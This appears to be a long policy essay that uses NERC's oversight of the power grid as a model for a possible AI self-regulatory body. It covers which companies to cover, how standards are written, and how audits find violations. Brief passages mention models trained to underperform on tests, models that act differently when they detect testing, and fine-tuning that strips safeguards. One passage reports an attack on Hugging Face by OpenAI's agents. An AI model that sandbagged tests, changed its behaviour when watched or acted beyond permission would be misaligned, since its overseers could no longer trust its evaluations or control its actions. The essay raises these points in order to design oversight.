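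Measured capability comes closest to the risk itself, but the choice of measure matters. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He meant the limits to pace development. They would make a poor membership test, because models with similar loss can differ in capability. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Anthropic did not test every model in the same way. The companies also measure loss on different data, but the Sonnet comparison uses only one company's loss figures.

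Kaplan would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of developing the next system is done by AI. These tests would be a better basis for setting duties, but they are awkward for deciding which companies are members, because a body can't require a company to take them until it has authority over that company. A developer that wanted to stay out could also withhold its best model or train it to do badly on the tests.

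A workable rule could use a computation or spending threshold only to decide which companies must notify the supervisor, and set it low enough to include efficient developers. The supervisor would then test those companies' models and impose full duties on the few companies whose models proved capable enough. NERC could hardly assess 1,400 companies individually for its register, but an AI supervisor would have perhaps a dozen serious candidates and could give reasons for each decision.

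Thomas would also allow case-by-case designation, mainly for companies plainly structured to evade the rules. NERC's clause is broader because it depends on a company's effect on the grid, not its motives. An AI statute should copy NERC's approach, because a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply may have equally dangerous models without trying to evade the rules. A hostile administration could abuse this power to target a company, so companies need a quick appeal, as they have under NERC.

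Covering the right company may not be enough. OpenAI is a frontier developer by any of these tests, yet according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The gap was presumably in the conduct the law covers, and a register of companies cannot fix that.

### Foreign developers

The grid's nearest equivalent to a foreign AI developer is a Canadian utility, and Canadian authorities enforce NERC's standards in Canada. That arrangement suits two countries whose power lines connect and whose blackouts can cross the border. An American AI body would have to deal with companies in countries that may not cooperate.

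Thomas would make foreign developers follow the SRO's rules without giving them votes or board seats. He points out that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances for some tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for models in the United States. Since the SRO could not easily punish a company abroad, he would put the legal duty on American businesses. Cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on a foreign model could not offer it unless the SRO had certified the American version.

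This resembles the way the Western utilities used connection agreements to bring in new power plants. It should work fairly well on banks, hospitals and software companies, which buy from known suppliers and have something to lose. Thomas admits it won't stop a determined individual from reaching a foreign model over the internet, but he thinks business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That seems right for accidents, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to use a certified supplier.

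In the longer run, he favors mutual recognition, an idea from Google's white paper. Each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This would spare developers from repeating similar tests in every market, and no government would have to hand its most capable models to a rival's inspectors. But each country would have a reason to be lenient with its own companies, and the others could not readily check its classified results. Britain and the United States might manage it soon, but the United States and China would first need a way to verify each other's tests.

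### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has no single operator to regulate once people have downloaded it. Its developer may be abroad or have no commercial reason to seek American approval. Thomas would therefore have the supervisor, not the SRO, keep a register of cleared open-weight models. The public would pay for each model's first test. If a model failed, anyone who wanted to use it could propose a fix and pay for a second test. Companies could deploy an open-weight model only if it was on the register, and they would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned it to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

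With a register like this, a hundred companies would not each have to test the same model, and careful companies could check which models they may use. The attestation is harder to enforce. A small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards, and an inspector who sees only the finished product may not notice. Companies also often fine-tune models for harmless reasons, and the supervisor would not have enough staff to test every variant, so it would need a rule for when a modified model requires a new test.

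The register would not affect people who run models on their own machines. For open-weight models from American developers, the SRO has a better opportunity to act before release, when it can still stop the developer from releasing them. At that stage, testers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, because neither the developer nor the SRO can restore them after release.

### Models used only inside the company

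If an SRO's duties began only at release, its inspectors would be testing models a generation behind those the developers were using. A power plant can't affect the grid until it connects, and the owner of the line knows when it does, but a developer can use a new model for months without telling anyone outside. Anthropic's charts of December 4 include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it has not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's published figures also include an unreleased model from November.

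Internal use can also harm outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face, and models that help build their successors can pass on faults before anyone outside has examined them. Thomas would require internal models to pass safety evaluations before deployment and have the SRO audit the whole process, from the choice of training data onward.

A rule requiring evaluation before internal deployment needs to define internal deployment. Developers constantly run unfinished models to train and test them, so a ban on any use before evaluation would make evaluation impossible. A more practical rule would apply when a developer gives a model access to the internet, the company's own code or the work of training other models.

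The SRO would also have to know that the model exists. NERC's register of data centers would be little help, because it would list many sites large enough to train a frontier model without showing which of them were doing so. By a rough calculation, a 50 MW site filled with Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, could perform 10^26 training operations in about 80 days. (This assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip.) Cloud hosts could report their customers' large training runs, but a developer that owns its data centers has no host to report it.

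For those developers, the SRO would depend on notices from the company and on people who work there. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that outsiders currently can't see what happens inside AI laboratories. A statute could require every developer on the register to give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. It would still miss a laboratory that had released nothing, reported nothing and trained its model on its own chips, unless an employee, a supplier or an investor told the supervisor.

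## How the standards are written and how long it takes

Registration requires very little of a company until someone writes a standard that applies to it. For grid standards, the industry does most of the writing. NERC's first standards for data centers, which reached FERC in November 2026, went through the usual steps, but faster than most standards do.

### From a request to a binding rule

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming the process, explains that the request should include a technical justification and a discussion of benefits and costs. An elected Standards Committee can accept the request, send it back, reject it or wait for more evidence. The committee accepted the data-center request on March 18, 2026, and companies had until April 30 to comment, according to a timeline from PJM (2026).

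The committee then appoints a drafting team, whose members are mostly industry experts with other jobs. The team publishes a draft for comment and puts it to a ballot. Voters belong to ten segments: transmission owners, regional grid operators, utilities that serve retail customers, utilities that depend on other companies' lines, generators, brokers and marketers, large electricity users, small users, governments and regulators, and the Regional Entities. A corporate group can vote in several segments, but NERC (2026) allows it only one vote in each.

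NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) says a draft passes if at least 75% of those who signed up for that ballot respond and a two-thirds majority of the weighted vote approves it. Each segment has equal weight regardless of its size, but it loses weight if fewer than ten of its members vote. A "no" vote before the final ballot counts only if the voter explains it.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) works through an invented ballot. In the first segment, 200 voters say yes and 40 say no, so 83.3% are in favor. In the fifth, 7 say yes and 10 say no, so 41.2% are in favor. Both percentages count equally. A simple count of all the votes would give 75% in favor, but the average across the eight segments that voted is 68.6%, barely enough to pass. The segments for large and small electricity users cast no votes, so they are left out of the average. Critics say such ballots favor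 utilities.

If a draft fails, the team revises it and tries again. Once it passes, NERC's board of trustees can adopt it and send it to FERC. After FERC approves a standard, companies usually get a year or more to buy equipment and train staff before it takes effect.

The data-center standards reached FERC about eight months after the committee accepted the request. That was ahead of PJM's July timeline, which scheduled the board vote for December. Most projects take longer. In 2023, for example, NERC started a project to require the owners of solar, wind and battery plants to report certain disturbances. FERC approved the result in June 2026, according to Texas RE.

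### The 2010 dispute over the ballot

In 2007 NERC expected to write most standards in 12 months and the more complicated ones in 15. By 2010 the average standard took 21.7 months, according to First and Faugust. FERC was partly responsible for the backlog. When it approved the first 83 standards in 2007, it ordered changes to 56 of them, with more than 330 instructions. In 2008 it approved NERC's first cybersecurity standards and ordered 106 changes to them. Companies complained that they could not spare enough experts for all the drafting teams. After three years NERC had responded to only about 15% of the 2007 instructions.

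In March 2010 FERC set deadlines for some of the overdue work. It also ordered NERC to change its rules so that a failed ballot could not stop NERC from responding to a FERC directive. FERC cited a project that voters had delayed indefinitely by "balloting down" the change it wanted, and called this a misuse of the process.

NERC and the trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards, which Congress had left to NERC's expertise. FERC replied that they had misunderstood. NERC could propose a different solution if it worked equally well, and anyone who thought a directive unlawful could challenge it in court. But once a directive was final, NERC had to respond to it, though it could choose how.

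NERC then wrote a rule, known as Section 321, for when the ordinary process fails to produce a standard that satisfies a directive. The board can return the draft with instructions, or call a technical conference and hold another ballot with a 60% threshold. It can also have the Standards Committee or NERC's managers prepare a draft. FERC approved the rule in 2011, but the board did not use it until 2024.

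The backlog shrank during those years. By March 2016 FERC had issued 819 directives on standards, and NERC had dealt with 773. NERC and the industry began to argue for a "steady state", saying that the hundred or so standards were nearly complete and that companies needed a rest from constant changes. Some of the pruning that followed was sensible, and FERC itself had suggested removing redundant requirements. But Thomas predicts that an SRO without pressure will write one adequate set of rules and stop, and this period fits his prediction fairly well. NERC also decided during this period that it did not need a standard on cold weather.

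### Cold weather

In February 2011 a cold spell in the Southwest froze equipment at power plants and caused widespread outages. NERC began work on a standard, but in 2013 one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority because it judged that the 2011 outages had had only isolated effects and that voluntary guidelines were adequate. NERC ended the project. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps".

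Another cold spell disrupted the grid in 2014, and NERC again relied on guidelines and training seminars. After a third cold spell in 2018, it started a new standards project. One report found that in 2019 a third of the plant owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter, although the guidance had been available for years.

In February 2021, before NERC had finished, a winter storm hit Texas and neighboring states. So many plants failed that operators had to cut off customers to keep the Texas grid from collapsing. It was the largest controlled power cut in American history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for days, and hundreds died. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the state's economic losses at $80 billion to $130 billion.

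A binding standard might not have prevented the disaster. Frozen equipment was the largest cause of the plant failures, but many plants also ran short of natural gas, and NERC has no authority over gas wells and pipelines. Still, the 2011 outages had shown ten years earlier that frozen equipment could cause outages.

NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards in June 2021 and FERC approved them that August. NERC had begun the project before the Texas outages, because of the 2018 event. The standards required owners to prepare plans for cold weather, inspect their freeze protection each year and train their staff. They took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the Southwest outages.

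The second set was stricter, because it required owners to fix plants that could not withstand specified temperatures. FERC approved it in February 2023 but gave NERC twelve months to correct several weaknesses. Owners of existing plants had 60 months to install freeze protection, which FERC considered too long. Some repairs had no deadline. Owners could declare themselves exempt for technical, commercial or operational reasons, without anyone checking. FERC accepted that some plants needed exemptions, but it wanted objective criteria and an authority to review each claim.

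A revised version took effect in October 2024, and FERC ordered further changes. Voters could not agree on them, so the board invoked Section 321 in January 2025. The resulting standard, EOP-012-3, took effect on October 1, 2025 (Texas RE, 2025). A companion standard on daily operations took effect the same day. FERC had approved it in February 2024 (Troutman Energy Report, *NERC News*), so companies had more than 19 months to prepare.

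### Two standards written to a deadline

In April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a blackout. The attack got little public attention until February 2014, when the Wall Street Journal described it in detail and senators asked FERC what it was doing about such threats. On March 7 FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC shortened its comment and voting periods and filed the standard in 77 days. FERC approved it that November, and it took effect in October 2015.

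The standard was quick to write partly because it leaves the hardest decisions to the companies. Owners must work out which of their substations could cause a cascade if destroyed, assess the threats to those sites, and make a security plan. An outsider reviews each step. The standard does not prescribe walls, cameras or guards. Its original wording covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. FERC saw a loophole in this, because nobody had defined "widespread", and ordered NERC to delete the word. NERC is still revising the standard, and a fourth version was on the agenda for adoption at the board's mid-2026 meeting, according to NERC (2026).

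The standard requiring solar and wind plants to keep running through brief disturbances, or "ride through" them, was more contentious. In October 2023 FERC ordered a series of standards for these plants, and this one was in the first group, due in November 2024. It failed several ballots because voters disagreed about whether to exempt existing plants that would be very expensive to modify. With the deadline approaching, the board used Section 321 for the first time and called a technical conference. The drafters revised the exemption, the standard passed an ordinary ballot, and NERC met the deadline. The board never had to impose its own text, but its readiness to do so probably helped, although the conference also gave the drafters useful advice.

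| Standard | Early event that revealed the danger | Work ordered or begun | Filed with FERC | Approved by FERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cold-weather standards | February 2011 | 2019 | June 2021 | August 2021 |
| Physical security | April 2013 | March 2014 | May 2014 | November 2014 |
| Ride-through for solar and wind | August 2016 | October 2023 | November 2024 | July 2025 |
| Data centers, first phase | July 2024 | March 2026 | November 2026 | Pending |

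In all four cases, NERC took longer to start writing a binding standard than to write it. The ride-through standard took about 13 months to draft, but seven years passed between the California wildfire and FERC's order, during which NERC relied mostly on voluntary guidance. Deciding earlier to stop relying on guidance could have saved years, while a faster ballot would have saved months. FERC's power to order a standard is therefore more valuable than any improvement to the drafting process.

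Deadlines can also lead to important standards being postponed. The July 2026 order on data centers let NERC submit the "essential actions" first and the rest in phases. FERC wants a plan for the second phase by March 1, 2027. NERC met the first deadline by postponing what is probably the most important standard, on how data centers must behave during a disturbance.

### Reforming the process

NERC changed its rules again in 2023. Section 321 had covered only failures to answer a FERC directive. A new Section 322 lets the board order a standard on its own initiative in extraordinary circumstances. If the usual process fails, the board can make sure that NERC completes the standard. NERC also gave up its accreditation as an ordinary standards organization, which had tied it to a formal consensus procedure. It shortened some comment periods and allowed a drafting team to skip the final ballot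 if the draft had already received at least 85% approval.

NERC's staff found that these changes saved only a modest amount of time. Reformers had wanted to require a shorter comment procedure for requests that technical committees had already reviewed, but the industry would not support a requirement. NERC instead clarified the Standards Committee's discretion. After this change, more of these requests went through the longer procedure than before.

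The number of registered voters also fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and four of the ten segments had never had enough members to receive their full voting weight. Some companies said they could no longer keep up with the drafts. A faster process may make this worse, since small utilities need time to work out what a proposal would cost them.

In February 2025 the board set up a task force to redesign the process. The task force's white paper found that NERC had no consistent way of ranking projects, so work on a serious risk could move more slowly than work on a minor one. The options included having a panel of experts rank proposals twice a year and creating a separate track for FERC's directives, where no one would have to show again that a standard was necessary. According to Mitchell, in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, the board accepted the task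 force's final recommendations in February 2026, including the twice-yearly ranking, and NERC has begun to carry them out. It is too early to tell whether the changes work. The data-center standards were written quickly, but they had a federal deadline and the attention of the whole industry.

### Which AI duties an inspector could prove

Writing standards quickly is little use if nobody can enforce them. FERC has said since 2006 that a standard should be unambiguous and give a clear measure of compliance. In its manual, NERC asks drafters to specify who must do what, under what conditions, and with what result. It distinguishes duties to achieve an outcome, duties to take an action that reduces a risk, and duties to have a capability.

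NERC's cold-weather standards define extreme cold as a specific temperature for each plant, which avoids arguments over what owners must prepare for. Only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000 have been that cold or colder, and owners must assess their equipment against that temperature. NERC could define it this way because weather stations had recorded decades of hourly temperatures. AI developers have no comparable record of how often models fail dangerously, so most of the first AI rules would have to require actions instead of outcomes.

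| Duty on an AI developer | What would prove a breach | What the rule must define |
|---|---|---|
| Run a named test before release and file the results | The model is public and there is no result for that version | When a modified model counts as new; how hard testers must try to bring out dangerous abilities |
| Report an incident within a set time | Internal messages show that the company knew earlier | What an incident is; when the clock starts |
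| Protect model weights with listed controls | An inspector finds a control missing | The list, and who updates it |
| Add safeguards once a test score passes a limit | The score and the release records | A test that tracks the real danger |
| Release only safe models | Often nothing, until someone is hurt | "Safe" |

Incident reporting is the easiest of these to copy from the grid, where companies must report certain events within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline is easy to check, but the definition of a reportable incident needs more work, since the California law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A better rule would list specific events, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without permission,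 and require a report even if no harm followed.

Security standards can also take the form of a checklist, but broad goals must first be turned into items an inspector can check. In 2024 RAND, a research organization, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. An inspector can't observe whether a laboratory would defeat a foreign intelligence service, but can check whether the weights are encrypted, how many employees can copy them, and whether a hired team managed to steal them in an exercise. A rule should therefore name those controls and exercises. It would need regular updates, because attackers improve and a company can satisfy an old list while its weights remain easy to steal.

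Tests are harder to specify. A developer might run the required test on an early version and release a later one, or make little effort to get the model to misbehave. The rule could require testing of the release version, set a minimum effort and let outside testers repeat the work. This would make it possible to prove that a developer skipped or weakened a test. A model that passed could still be harmful, because the test might miss an ability or the model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

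"The model is safe" can't yet serve as a standard, because nobody can list everything that users might ask a general-purpose model to do, or calculate its responses without running it. Such a rule would be enforceable mainly after an accident, and even then the developer could argue that no one could have foreseen the failure. The grid has a roughly comparable standard that planners can check in advance, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single major line or generator. They can simulate each loss in turn because they understand the physics and can list the components.

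An SRO could avoid this difficulty by requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, rather than requiring that the model be safe. The developer would submit its test results and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, and examiners would decide whether they were good enough. The SRO could easily prove that a developer had released a model without approval. The examiners would still have to make a difficult judgment, but they would make it before the release, and their reasons could be reviewed on appeal. Thomas suggests that the SRO could require company safety officers who sign off on evaluations to hold a license. The SRO could also prove that an officer had signed a false statement.

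Provable duties can give a false sense of security. A laboratory might file every report on time, keep a perfect list of security controls and still release a dangerous model. But these duties are worth having from the start because they would produce the records that drafters need to write better duties later. For example, NERC could set a temperature for each power plant only because the necessary measurements already existed.

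### Keeping up with new models

Frontier models change much faster than the grid. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 by June 2026 and Fable 5.2 by early December. If it kept releasing a model about every six months, it would release three more in the 21.7 months that a NERC standard took on average in 2010. Even the eight months that NERC spent on the data-center standards would be longer than one release cycle, and that excludes the time for the supervisor to approve a standard and for companies to prepare.

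The binding rules should cover what stays the same from one model to the next. A rule such as "Run every test on the current list before release" could last for years, while the list changed every few months. The supervisor would approve each new list within a short fixed period, perhaps two weeks, so that the private body never made law alone. Some tests would have to stay secret, because publishing a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons would itself be dangerous. NERC's manual has a separate procedure for standards on confidential issues, which an AI body could adapt.

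An AI body also shouldn't copy NERC's ballot. Among twelve developers with one vote each, a two-thirds rule would let any five block a standard. Dividing them into segments would hardly help, because most would belong to the same one. Thomas leaves out a general ballot. Technical staff would draft the rules, with engineers on loan from the developers, and a board with an independent majority would approve them. This should be quicker than a ballot, but drafters would miss some of the objections a ballot reveals. They could still learn of many of them through a short public comment period and trials of new tests before the tests become compulsory.

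Thomas would let the supervisor impose its own rule if the SRO missed a deadline or wrote an inadequate standard. FERC can set deadlines, and its experience suggests that they work, since NERC met them for physical security, ride-through and data centers. FERC's experience also suggests that an SRO needs a way to adopt standards that its members oppose, which NERC lacked in 2010.

The threat to write the rule is harder to judge, because FERC has never had that power. Developers would probably prefer their own draft to one from officials who know less about their systems, but they would not take the threat seriously if the supervisor lacked the staff to write a usable rule. The word "inadequate" could also lead to disputes, and because Thomas would allow courts to review them, a developer could sue to delay the rule for another release cycle. Congress could reduce both problems by letting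 the supervisor's rule take effect during litigation and expire once the supervisor approved a replacement from the SRO. The temporary rule could be as simple as a ban on releasing any covered model until outside testers have finished a named set of tests, which would give developers a strong reason to write a better one.

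## How violations are found

Even a clear rule does little good unless someone checks whether companies follow it. On the grid, the Regional Entities do most of the checking, but companies find and report most violations themselves.

### Audits and spot checks

NERC's rules require an audit at least every three years for the companies that run the grid from minute to minute, such as those that keep supply and demand in balance. For most other companies, the Regional Entity decides how often to audit. The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO) bases the type and frequency of its checks on the risk each company poses, according to its *Compliance Monitoring & Enforcement* page.

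The Regional Entity announces an audit 270 days ahead and sends a formal notice 90 days ahead, according to NERC's mid-year report, *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025). MRO's template *Audit Notification Letter* has spaces for the dates of on-site and off-site work, the period under review and the company's registered functions. The audit team, whose leader has special training, first reads documents off site and then usually spends about a week with the company.

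Auditors want records of the work itself, such as maintenance logs, equipment settings, training certificates and lists of people who can enter a control center. They can't read everything, so they pick samples and interview the staff responsible. Much of this evidence would help someone attack the utility. Companies therefore put sensitive files in a Secure Evidence Locker, separate from the system regional staff use to track cases.

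A spot check covers fewer requirements and needs much less notice. The Regional Entity can use one to verify what a company has reported, to follow up on a disturbance, or to look into a risk it is concerned about.

These inspections reach companies that would not report themselves. The February 2026 edition of the Western Electricity Coordinating Council's *Oversight Trends Update* describes one company with a limited understanding of its obligations, missing or outdated documents, and inadequate internal controls. Such a company will probably not notice its own violations, which is a good reason to keep auditing even when companies report most violations themselves.

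### What companies report about themselves

In a self-certification, a company states in writing whether it complied with particular standards over a given period. For 2025, WECC required self-certifications on physical security, extreme weather and changes in the generating mix. The answers were useful because WECC's staff reviewed them. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* for May 2026 reports that the staff found many companies had weak controls over the contractors who help protect their less critical computer systems. The staff also had recommendations on cold weather, including on how companies calculate the extreme temperature that their plants must withstand.

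In a self-report, a company describes what happened, how it found out, and how it will fix the problem. Companies that have shown they can find and correct their own mistakes may instead log minimal-risk violations and send in the log periodically. Reporting tends to earn a company more lenient treatment.

Regional staff want to hear about some problems before a violation happens. ReliabilityFirst is the regional body for much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic area. Its *CMEP May 2026 Update Letter* (2026) tells companies to contact it if a shortage of vendors will make them miss a deadline.

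Anyone can also complain to NERC or a Regional Entity and ask that their name be kept confidential, so an engineer whose managers ignore a problem can report it outside the company. After a disturbance, investigators work backward from the damage, using recordings of voltage and frequency from many points on the network. The inquiry into the September 2011 blackout, for example, found problems that ordinary monitoring had missed, but only after customers had lost power.

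All these methods depend on the power to demand information. WECC took action three times in the first part of 2026 because companies failed to provide data it requested. A voluntary body could ask for the same data, but a member that refused would risk only its membership.

### Choosing targets by risk

NERC used to publish a yearly list of standards for active monitoring, and auditors checked every company with a given function against it. This was easy to defend as fair, but auditors spent much of their time on companies that could do little harm. Around 2015, NERC and the Regional Entities began choosing their targets by risk.

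NERC and the Regional Entities, together called the ERO Enterprise, start with a joint annual plan that lists the year's main dangers. The *2026 CMEP IP* lists dangers similar to those for 2025. The Regional Entity then assesses each company's inherent risk, the harm a failure there could do to the grid, given the company's equipment, location and role. Next it considers the company's internal controls, such as an automatic alert when maintenance is overdue or a second engineer who checks new settings. The Regional Entity uses all this to write an oversight plan that sets out what it will check, how, and how often.

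In the year to May 2026, WECC made control over who can log in to critical systems a priority in its audits and spot checks of high- and medium-risk companies, but not of low-risk ones. It made emergency planning, including for cold weather, a priority for self-certification at all three risk levels.

A risk rating can go out of date. In February, WECC noticed that a growing proportion of self-reports on the most-reported standards came from medium-risk companies, particularly those quickly adding solar, wind and battery plants, so it examined these companies more closely. Ratings of controls also depend on judgment. In mid-2025, about ten years after the change, NERC and the Regional Entities were still developing a common process for identifying and assessing controls. Until they finish, two regions could assess the same controls and disagree about how much auditing a company needs.

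The change still made sense for the grid, where six regional staffs have to watch well over a thousand companies. An AI body with about a dozen members would have little reason to rank them, but it would have to choose which of each member's many models, tests and internal uses to check.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Across all regions, companies and inspectors reported 863 possible violations in the first half of 2025, about as many as in the same months of 2024. Companies found nearly 80% of them through their own controls. Of the violations that the Regional Entities finished processing in those six months, less than 10% posed a moderate or serious risk.

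The most frequently reported violations are of NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which cover the cyber and physical security of the grid. Five of these standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most-reported standard outside that group, on maintaining the devices that disconnect faulty equipment, accounted for 89. In the first half of the year, the three most-reported CIP standards covered the security of computer systems, changes to their configuration, and staff access and training.

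These totals are a poor guide to where the grid is weakest. A utility that checks 1,000 devices for updates every month performs 12,000 checks a year. If it does 99.99% of them correctly, it will still break the rule about once a year. NERC likewise says it expects more violations of standards that govern frequent tasks.

Rare violations can matter more than common ones. ReliabilityFirst's *Risk and Compliance Committee Agenda* (2026) lists vegetation as an enforcement priority because trees have touched or grown too close to power lines. ReliabilityFirst's territory includes northeastern Ohio, where overgrown trees helped start the 2003 blackout.

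ReliabilityFirst, a regional entity, received 372 violations in 2024, 475 in 2025, and 251 by July 23, 2026, a pace of about 450 a year. Companies reported or logged most of the 2026 cases themselves. In the West, self-reports under the CIP standards have risen by 50% in four years, and WECC noted increases in missed software patches and lapses in physical security. More violations may not mean worse conduct, because WECC lists better internal controls and new versions of standards among the causes of self-reports, and a single faulty compliance program can produce reports from several related companies.

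RTO Insider reports that the total backlog fell by nearly 50% in 2025. MRO's backlog has fallen by 82% in five years, to roughly a year's worth of cases, according to its enforcement director (Ward, *MRO Achieves Record Efficiency in Noncompliance Processing; Realignment Set for 2026*). ReliabilityFirst closed 228 cases in less than 180 days each between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with 37 in the previous three years.

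Some of this speed comes from doing less work on each case. Ward credits reorganization, cooperation between departments, and a pilot program in which NERC and FERC shortened the handling of minor violations. Shortening the process is reasonable if staff correctly identify which violations are minor. Backlogs can also last for years. ReliabilityFirst received 211 more violations than it processed in 2021 and 2022, and by July 2026 it had made up only 129 of them.

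Companies can fix a fault while its case is still open, so a slow case doesn't necessarily mean a slow repair. NERC says about 80% of repairs completed over the past five years took no more than six months from the report. This figure leaves out unfinished repairs, so the share of all repairs done that quickly is probably somewhat lower.

### What the self-report share can show

NERC regards large numbers of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at catching their own mistakes. This view has some merit, since a company that reports a missed update on one server must at least have a way of noticing it. Otherwise, the missed update might not be found until an auditor checked that server, which could take years.

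The share of known violations that companies report themselves is much harder to interpret, because a high share can come from honest companies or from auditors who miss a lot. Suppose that companies in one region commit 110 violations in a year and companies in another commit 1,000. In each region, companies report 80 and auditors find another 20. The self-report share is 80% in both, but 10 violations go unnoticed in the first region and 900 in the second.

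Leniency also raises the share of violations that companies report themselves. If reporting a minor violation brings almost no penalty, a company will report many of them, but it may still keep quiet about a serious one that could bring a large fine. Long notice before an audit has a similar effect, because a company that knows auditors are coming in nine months can search its own records and report what it finds. Those violations count as self-reports, although the company might not have looked without the audit.

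A better test would have auditors pick companies at random and search the same records the companies had searched, without first seeing what they had reported. If the auditors found 50 violations at a company that had already reported 40 of them, its own controls would seem to catch about 80% of violations. That estimate would still be somewhat too high, because violations that a company's staff overlook are often hard for auditors to find too. Ordinary audits can't provide a reliable estimate for the whole industry, because the Regional Entities choose which companies to audit by risk and check only some of the standards.

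### Who checks the inspectors

FERC has not always known how closely NERC watched the Regional Entities. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) recounts that FERC had asked NERC for a "definitive statement" of whether NERC had audited the Regional Entities' programs during the latest review period. If NERC had not, it was to plan to audit them within 18 months or justify another method.

NERC now reviews a sample of regional audits. For audits that began in 2024, its staff asked whether another party could reasonably have reached the same conclusions, and whether the Regional Entity had given notice on time and assigned a properly trained audit leader. The review of audits from 2025 covers their findings on cold weather and physical security.

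NERC and FERC staff also jointly examine a sample of the minor cases that the Regional Entities close by simplified procedures. This helps prevent a Regional Entity from shrinking its backlog by calling serious violations minor. However, the sample contains only violations that somebody has already found, so reviewers can use it to check whether regional staff judged those violations correctly, but not how many others they missed.

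FERC's own security audits come closer to testing that, because its staff look at companies directly. In fiscal 2025, they found that most of the companies' procedures met the CIP standards but that some possible violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. The individual audits are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had already reported those problems. The result suggests that the regional system is not missing widespread failure, but it isn't enough to estimate how much goes unnoticed.

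### A missed patch, from discovery to closure

Utilities have frequent opportunities to violate the rules on software patches. The system security standard requires them to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, they must install the patches that apply or write a plan to reduce the risk in the meantime.

Suppose a technician adds a server to a control center and forgets to enter it in the inventory. The monthly patch check relies on the inventory, so nobody looks for the server's patches. Four months later, an employee finds the server while comparing the inventory with the machines on the network. The company installs the missing patches and searches for other machines with the same problem. It then files a self-report with the dates, the cause and the steps it has taken.

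Regional staff first check that the standard applied to that server and that the report doesn't duplicate an earlier one. Then they assess the risk. They would ask whether the server connected to the internet, what an attacker could have done from it, and whether the missing patches fixed flaws that attackers were already using. They also review the company's history, because a second violation with the same cause suggests that the first repair failed.

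If the server was well protected and the company has a clean history, the case will probably end as a compliance exception, a record of a minimal-risk violation that the company corrects without a penalty. The company has to keep proof of the fix, and NERC and FERC may later select the case for their joint sample. The most useful fix is to compare the inventory with the network automatically, since installing the patches alone would leave the next forgotten server exposed.

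The same process can end in a fine if the problem is broader. Orange and Rockland Utilities, near New York City, began an internal review in the fall of 2019 and found errors in how it had rated 17 facilities. A rating is the most power that equipment can safely carry, and it should reflect the weakest component along the path. The company had not considered every component, had incomplete documents and had not formally trained its staff to rate equipment. It reported itself to the Northeast Power Coordinating Council and corrected the ratings, some upward and some downward. The penalty was $102,000, according to Certrec's *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000*. An outside auditor who sampled a few lines could easily have missed the pattern, which the company found through a systematic review by people who knew the equipment.

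### What an AI auditor would need

This difficulty would be worse for an AI auditor, because a developer's staff know far more about its models than anyone could learn in a week-long visit. The auditor would need several kinds of evidence, since a developer could leave something out of any one of them.

| Evidence | What it would help an auditor check | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Which models exist, and whether the company tested them at the stages it promised | The company leaves out a training run |
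| Testing records, including failed and abandoned tests | Whether the company reported only its best results | The tests covered an earlier version |
| The model itself, with and without its safeguards | Whether outsiders get the same results | The auditor lacks the time or skill to bring out dangerous abilities |
| A list of internal deployments and what each model can access | Whether a model began sensitive work before its evaluation | Employees use the model informally in ways the list omits |
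| Private interviews with staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | Employees fear for their jobs |
| Incident reports and the raw logs behind them | Whether the company notices and reports what goes wrong | There are too many logs to read |

An auditor most needs access to the model when checking claims about what it can do. The auditor must also know that the model being tested is the one the company released. One way to check this is with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of trained parameters that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor could record the fingerprint during testing and later compare it with that of the model on the company's servers. This would not catch changes to the software around the model, such as its instructions or the tools it can use, so the auditor would also need records of those. Newer models also detect more often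 that they are being tested, which makes the results weaker audit evidence.

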